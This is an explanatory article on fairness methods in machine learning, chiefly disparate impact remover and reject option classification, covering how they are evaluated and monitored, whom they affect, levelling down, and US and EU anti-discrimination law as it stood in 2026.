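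Perrone and colleagues report results on the same validation data that guided their search, so their accuracy figures are probably somewhat too high. *Fair Bayesian Optimization*, a tutorial for AutoGluon, the software that contains their method, guides its search with what it calls the test set. It looks for a random forest with an SPD below 0.01 and scores every candidate on the same 300 German Credit records. Even if the two groups were the same size, the standard error of the SPD would be about five times that limit. The code also pairs the shuffled test records with group labels in their original order, so the SPD it calculates does not compare the real groups.

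Newer systems search over more of the pipeline. *FairRF* tunes a random forest and flips the protected attribute in a share of the training records. It uses an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best settings found so far, and returns a Pareto front of accuracy and SPD. A full run took about ten minutes on the researchers' server. FairRF had the smallest SPD in seven of eight comparisons with ordinary classifiers. But for comparisons with methods that return one model, the researchers averaged the results across the front, whereas a user would pick one setting, which could be much fairer or more accurate than that average.

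Simões and Correia also use an evolutionary algorithm, but combine all their measures into one weighted score. The score includes the true positive rate because a search for fairness could otherwise select a model that refuses everyone. Their search chooses the model and which records and features to keep. Compared with a search for predictive performance alone, it improved average fairness by 14.5% and lowered predictive performance by 9.4% across three datasets.

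Researchers often compare fronts by hypervolume, the area between a front and a fixed point that represents poor results. A larger area means better or more varied trade-offs. *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* (2025) calculates hypervolume from fronts built with test results. This can be a reasonable way to compare methods if each gets the same number of attempts. But a developer can't use it to predict how one setting from the front would perform on new people, since some settings are on the front only because of chance results on the test data.

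### When the population changes

A stored repair relies on each group's features keeping the same distribution. In Feldman and colleagues' invented test scores, women have a mean of 550 and men a mean of 400, and full repair gives both groups a mean of 475. If the men's mean later rises to 450, the stored repair still treats 400 as an average score for a man, so it gives men a mean of 550 and women a mean of 475. A threshold of 475 then selects 84% of men and 50% of women, even though women's unrepaired scores are still higher on average.

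ROC can add to the error. If the developer had used a partial repair and relied on ROC to close the remaining gap, men would also have kept a lower threshold than women.

Recalculating the repair for each new batch of applicants would avoid this reversal. Both groups would then have a mean of 500, and the same threshold would select 63% of each. But an applicant's repaired score would depend on who else was in the batch, and ranks in a small batch are unreliable. The repaired scores would also have a different distribution from those the classifier was trained on, so its accuracy could fall.

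The SPD is easy to monitor because calculating it requires only decisions and group membership. Accuracy takes longer to check. A lender may wait years to learn who repays, and it never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

Narla tested CUSUM, a monitoring method that keeps a running total of the amount by which the gap in selection rates exceeds 0.11 at each check. It raises an alert when the total passes 0.1. A steady gap of 0.16 adds 0.05 each time, so the alert comes at the third check. A single gap of 0.16 would not trigger an alert, which reduces false alarms from random variation.

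Narla simulated a shift that gradually reversed 60% of each model's change in the gap. Of 21 models with group thresholds, nine triggered an alert almost immediately because their gaps had never fallen below 0.1. Five more did so seven or eight checks after the shift began. The other seven never triggered an alert, including one whose gap reached almost 0.13. The simulation did not include DIR, and real shifts may be more sudden or affect the groups differently.

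Refitting ROC on recent scores is the quickest correction after an alert, but it needs recent labels if the search uses balanced accuracy. It also leaves the outdated repair in place, so the scores may still rank people badly. If the features have shifted, the developer should learn a new repair, retrain the classifier and choose λ and the margin again.

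## Whose outcomes change, and does the law allow it?

ROC changes decisions only for people near the threshold, in opposite directions for the two groups. DIR can change the decision for anyone whose features it alters, including people far from the threshold. Both methods treat people differently according to their group, which can be illegal even when the aim is to reduce discrimination.

### Who each method affects

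ROC keeps everyone in the same order within their group. DIR can change that order when it repairs several features, as in the earlier example with income and payment-history points.

Goethals, Favier and Calders (2024), in *Reranking individuals*, measured how much the ranking of people changes when a neural network is trained on repaired data. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair of people and −1 if they disagree on every pair. The last column shows tau converted into the share of pairs that swap places, ignoring ties.

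| Dataset | Kendall's tau after DIR | Pairs that swap places |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.770 | 11.5% |
| Law school | 0.870 | 6.5% |
| Student performance | 0.890 | 5.5% |
| COMPAS | 0.917 | 4.2% |
| Dutch census | 0.992 | 0.4% |

Retraining a neural network can reorder people even without a repair, so DIR may not account for all of these swaps. The new order is also not necessarily worse, since on Adult the chance that the model ranked a random high earner above a random low earner rose from 84.3% to 85%.

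Goethals and colleagues also prove that correcting biased scores requires reordering people within a group only if the bias changed their order. If employers underpaid all women by 10%, the scores would still rank women correctly, and a lower threshold for women would be enough. If employers underpaid mothers more than other women, a fair correction would have to move mothers up the ranking. DIR does not detect this kind of bias, so it may move the wrong people.

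Stacking can change the same person's score and then their decision. In the lender example, ROC with a margin of 0.15 cannot change the decisions for unprivileged applicants who score 0.2. Full repair raises 20 of them to 0.4, and ROC then approves them. If the margin stays at 0.15, the stack changes 80 of the 200 original decisions, compared with 40 for either method alone.

ROC can also reverse a change made by DIR. Suppose an unprivileged applicant's score falls from 0.52 to 0.47 after the repair, because the retrained model gives less weight to her strongest feature. DIR alone would turn her approval into a refusal, but ROC with a margin of 0.05 would approve her again. Goethals and colleagues ran DIR and ROC separately, so their results do not show how often either effect occurs.

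### Similar results, different people

Methods with similar accuracy and fairness can change the decisions of different people. *When mitigating bias is unfair* (Krco, Laugel and colleagues, 2023) compares several methods, including ROC but not DIR, on five datasets. On each dataset, fewer than 9% of the people whose predictions changed under at least one method had them changed under every method. Among methods that aim for equal selection rates, the share was below 2% on a dataset about credit card defaults.

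The overlap was low partly because the two methods changed such different numbers of predictions. On the credit card data, ROC changed 0.42% of predictions and exponentiated gradient reduction (EGR) changed 18.41%, so the overlap could not have been much above 2% even if EGR had changed every prediction that ROC did. EGR was also almost nine points less accurate than ROC on that dataset, so the two were hardly equivalent.

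The results for Adult are more informative, because three of the methods had similar accuracy and all came close to parity:

| | Men selected | Women selected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mitigation | 27.9% | 8.8% | 84.5% |
| Learning fair representations | 17.4% | 17.9% | 81.7% |
| Adversarial debiasing | 14.5% | 14.1% | 83.2% |
| ROC | 9.3% | 8.8% | 82.3% |

ROC closed the gap by cutting the number of men selected by two-thirds, without selecting any more women. Krco and colleagues set θ to 0.86, at which the original rule should also approve every woman who scores above 0.14, so their version seems to have changed only men's predictions.

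AIF360's version of ROC had the opposite effect on Adult in Goethals and colleagues' experiment. It raised the overall selection rate from 24.7% to 39.3% and lowered accuracy from 80.6% to 72.8%. SPD can be small in either case, so developers should report each group's selection rate before and after mitigation.

ROC can also change very little. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) tested six methods on a system that warns universities about struggling students. ROC kept accuracy within half a point of the original, but it also had little effect on fairness.

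ROC usefully changes the same people's predictions every time if the model and settings stay the same. EGR changed an average of 18.9% of predictions on Adult, but only 0.06% of people had theirs changed in all ten runs. *Different Horses for Different Courses* (2024) later found that most mitigation methods make individual predictions less stable than ordinary training does, though some much more than others. In a stack, if the model that ROC adjusts varies between runs, the people whose predictions ROC changes can vary too.

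Lenders and colleagues describe a related criticism, called cherry-picking, that a method can change predictions to improve a group measure without anyone checking whether the individual decisions make sense.

### Levelling down

The ROC result from Krco and colleagues is an example of levelling down, in which a gap closes because the better-off group loses and nobody gains. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) argues that developers can rarely justify this.

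If a cancer-screening system misses more cases among Black patients, its developers can flag more Black patients for follow-up, which catches more cancers but causes more false alarms. They can close any remaining gap by flagging fewer white patients, but this leaves more cancers undetected among white patients and helps no Black patient.

Mittelstadt and colleagues trace the problem to how developers choose models. Parity requires equal rates, but those rates can be high or low. A developer who then maximizes accuracy will change the least certain predictions in both groups, as ROC does.

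They propose levelling up instead, which sets a minimum rate for every group, so lowering a group's rate never counts as an improvement in itself. The table applies the approaches to the lender example.

| | Approved, privileged | Approved, unprivileged | Accuracy | Expected defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mitigation | 70 | 30 | 74% | 26 |
| ROC, margin 0.15 | 50 | 50 | 70% | 30 |
| Levelling down only | 30 | 30 | 66% | 14 |
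| Levelling up | 70 | 70 | 66% | 54 |
| Partial levelling up | 70 | 50 | 72% | 38 |

Levelling up takes no loan away from anyone, but it more than doubles the number of defaults. Partial levelling up gives the unprivileged group the same approval rate as ROC and leaves the privileged group's decisions unchanged, so it is more accurate than ROC but closes only half the gap between the groups. Mittelstadt and colleagues saw the same pattern on the Adult dataset, where full levelling up reduced accuracy more than ordinary parity did, and partial levelling up reduced it less.

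Neither form of levelling up is possible if the lender has money for only 100 loans, because each additional loan to one group means one fewer for the other. *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) therefore distinguishes levelling down from losses that limited resources make unavoidable. By this standard, the losses under ROC in the table are avoidable only if the lender could have made more loans.

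In *Software Fairness Dilemma*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how common levelling down is on tabular data. They applied eight bias mitigation methods, not including DIR or ROC, to 32 tasks with one protected attribute, giving 256 cases. The privileged group's selection rate fell significantly in 52.0% of cases and rose in 7.4%. The unprivileged group's rate rose in 64.1% and fell in 3.1%.

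Chen and colleagues conclude that these methods are zero-sum because one group gains while the other loses. This does not fully address the criticism by Mittelstadt and colleagues, who also object to losses that were not needed for the other group's gain. Chen and colleagues found that applying one of the best methods only to the unprivileged group avoided the privileged group's losses, and overall selection rates were only about one percentage point higher than when they applied it to everyone. However, this requires openly using a different procedure for each group.

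Levelling down also happens outside experiments. Under a legal settlement, Meta introduced a system to show ads for opportunities more evenly across groups. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) found that the system improved the metrics in the settlement but raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw the ads.

### When lower accuracy is not a loss

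If the labels record past discrimination, some of the accuracy a method loses was not worth keeping. Goethals and colleagues illustrate this with a model trained on biased pay records. Men and women with the same education should have the same chance of a high income, but the model gives each woman only 90% of the score it gives a similar man. With a threshold of 0.5, a woman needs an unbiased score of almost 0.56 to qualify, while a man needs 0.5.

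Lowering the women's threshold to 0.45 corrects this exactly but also lowers measured accuracy. A woman with a fair chance of 0.52 has a score of 0.468, so approving her is more likely than not to count as a mistake under the biased labels.

This argument supports approving more women, but not refusing more men. The original ROC rule with a margin of 0.05 would give women the right threshold, 0.45, but it would also raise men's to 0.55 and refuse some men who deserve approval. AIF360's version can produce the right thresholds, 0.45 for women and 0.50 for men, by using a threshold of 0.475 and a margin of 0.025. But it searches for the highest balanced accuracy on the biased labels, so it won't necessarily choose that pair.

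Mittelstadt and colleagues accept equal selection rates as a goal in areas such as hiring and lending, where past data probably reflect prejudice and people disagree about what the correct decisions would have been. Cancer screening is different because doctors can eventually establish who had cancer.

### *Ricci v. DeStefano*

Under US employment law, an employer can face legal risk whether it corrects a gap in selection rates or leaves it. If its model selects far fewer women than men, women may sue for disparate impact. If the employer then uses applicants' sex to change the results, the men it rejects may sue for disparate treatment.

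The Supreme Court considered this conflict in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). The city of New Haven discarded the results of its firefighter promotion exams because white candidates had done much better than Black candidates and the city feared a disparate-impact lawsuit. White and Hispanic firefighters who had done well sued, and the Court ruled 5–4 in their favour. Under the ruling, an employer can take such a step because of race only if it has strong evidence that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. A large gap in results is not enough, because the employer is not liable if the exam is relevant to the job and the employer has not refused an equally valid, less discriminatory alternative.

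The ruling still lets employers consider fairness when they design a test, before anyone takes it. Choosing features that produce a smaller gap resembles test design. ROC is harder to defend this way because it reverses an applicant's result based on their group.

The Civil Rights Act of 1991 is a more direct obstacle because it bars employers from adjusting scores on employment-related tests, or using different cutoffs, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. ROC uses different cutoffs, and DIR adjusts scores. An employer could argue that its model is not a test under the act, but relying on that argument would be a considerable risk.

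### Does hiding group membership help?

Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017) argue in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* that hiding group membership does not prevent different treatment. They studied methods that use the protected attribute during training but not when making decisions. By their argument, DIR may be no safer than ROC, even though its classifier never sees the protected attribute.

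In one simulation, past hiring depended only on work experience. Men averaged about 11 years and women about five. Women also tended to have longer hair. A fairness method that had no access to applicants' sex nearly equalised the hiring rates by favouring long hair. It rejected some women with short hair and more than 12 years of experience, and accepted some less experienced men with long hair.

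The same thing happened with real data on about 9,000 applicants to a master's programme. The researchers simulated discrimination by changing some admitted women's labels to rejections, then applied the method. The method changed 43 admissions in the test data to rejections, and five of those applicants were women, the group it was meant to help.

Lipton and colleagues prove that separate thresholds for each group are at least as accurate as any such method with the same selection rates. On the admissions data, the hidden method could not raise the disparate impact ratio above 0.776. Group thresholds reached 0.783 with the same accuracy, and about 1 with an additional accuracy loss of less than one point. On census income data, at the same accuracy, the ratio was 0.53 with group thresholds and 0.29 with the hidden method.

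Their proof does not directly cover DIR, which uses the protected attribute for every new applicant and is therefore harder to describe as blind to group membership. When there is a single score, full repair makes exactly the same decisions as ROC with the right margin, so a court that rejects group thresholds would have little reason to accept the repair. With several features, DIR may also be less accurate than group thresholds, and its effect on an individual is harder to explain.

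### The case for allowing corrections

Some legal scholars argue that using group membership to correct a model need not be discrimination. *The Neutrality Fallacy* (2024) examines this question under EU law, which permits positive action in favour of disadvantaged groups only within strict limits. Courts would probably find fairness methods unlawful if they treated these methods like quotas. But calling a correction positive action assumes that the original model was neutral. If the model was already discriminating, the correction may simply stop that discrimination.

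The US legal scholar Pauline Kim makes a similar argument about race. Designers can take race into account in many ways, and Kim argues that courts should first ask whether a particular way harms anyone because of their race. The designer would need the special justification that affirmative action requires only if it does.

These arguments are strongest when a developer can show that a model underestimates one group. They are weaker when the developer chose the ROC margin only to equalise selection rates, because a gap in selection rates does not prove that the scores were wrong.

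### US enforcement in late 2026

In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement a low priority. Several agencies have since gone further. The Federal Trade Commission has stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims, according to *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026). Law360 reports that the White House is reviewing the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's plan to withdraw its guidelines.

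The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) has cut back Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. In November 2025 it proposed removing disparate-impact liability from the regulation. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts community development association sued over the final changes on 29 October 2026. Their lawyers say the bureau eliminated or narrowed three longstanding protections (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). This is the second lawsuit against the changes, according to the title of Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

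Agencies have also withdrawn support for special purpose credit programmes, which let lenders design loans for disadvantaged groups. In June, the CFPB rescinded its guidance on them, according to PYMNTS's *CFPB Revokes Lending Guidance for Disadvantaged Borrowers* (2026). In August, seven agencies rescinded a 2022 statement encouraging the programmes, Volkova reports in *Federal agencies reverse Biden-era credit guidance* (2026). The programmes had been one of the clearer legal routes for lenders that wanted to consider group membership openly.

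The underlying statutes remain in force. Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, so workers can still sue, and states can enforce their own laws. Disparate impact claims are less secure in credit, because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not explicitly mention disparate impact. The ban on disparate treatment still applies in both areas. A US company therefore faces less federal pressure to close a gap between groups than it did before 2025, but still risks a lawsuit if it uses group membership to close it.

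### Sensitive data under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, lets providers of high-risk AI systems process sensitive data such as ethnicity when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. High-risk systems include those used for hiring and assessing creditworthiness. The provider must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must also restrict access, keep the data from other parties, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends.

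Sex and age are not sensitive data in this sense, so the special conditions do not apply to them, but general data-protection and equality law does. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the permission to other AI systems, and to organisations that use AI systems as well as those that develop them. Developers should check the text currently in force.

The act also requires human oversight of high-risk systems, though Lenders and colleagues point out that it gives little detail on how this should work. ROC reverses decisions automatically, so a company would have to add a review step.

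The duty to delete data on race or ethnicity is a particular problem for DIR and ROC because both require each new applicant's group for as long as the system is in use. By contrast, a developer can measure bias once and then delete the records. The permission in the 2024 act fits testing and retraining a model much better than using ethnicity in every decision.
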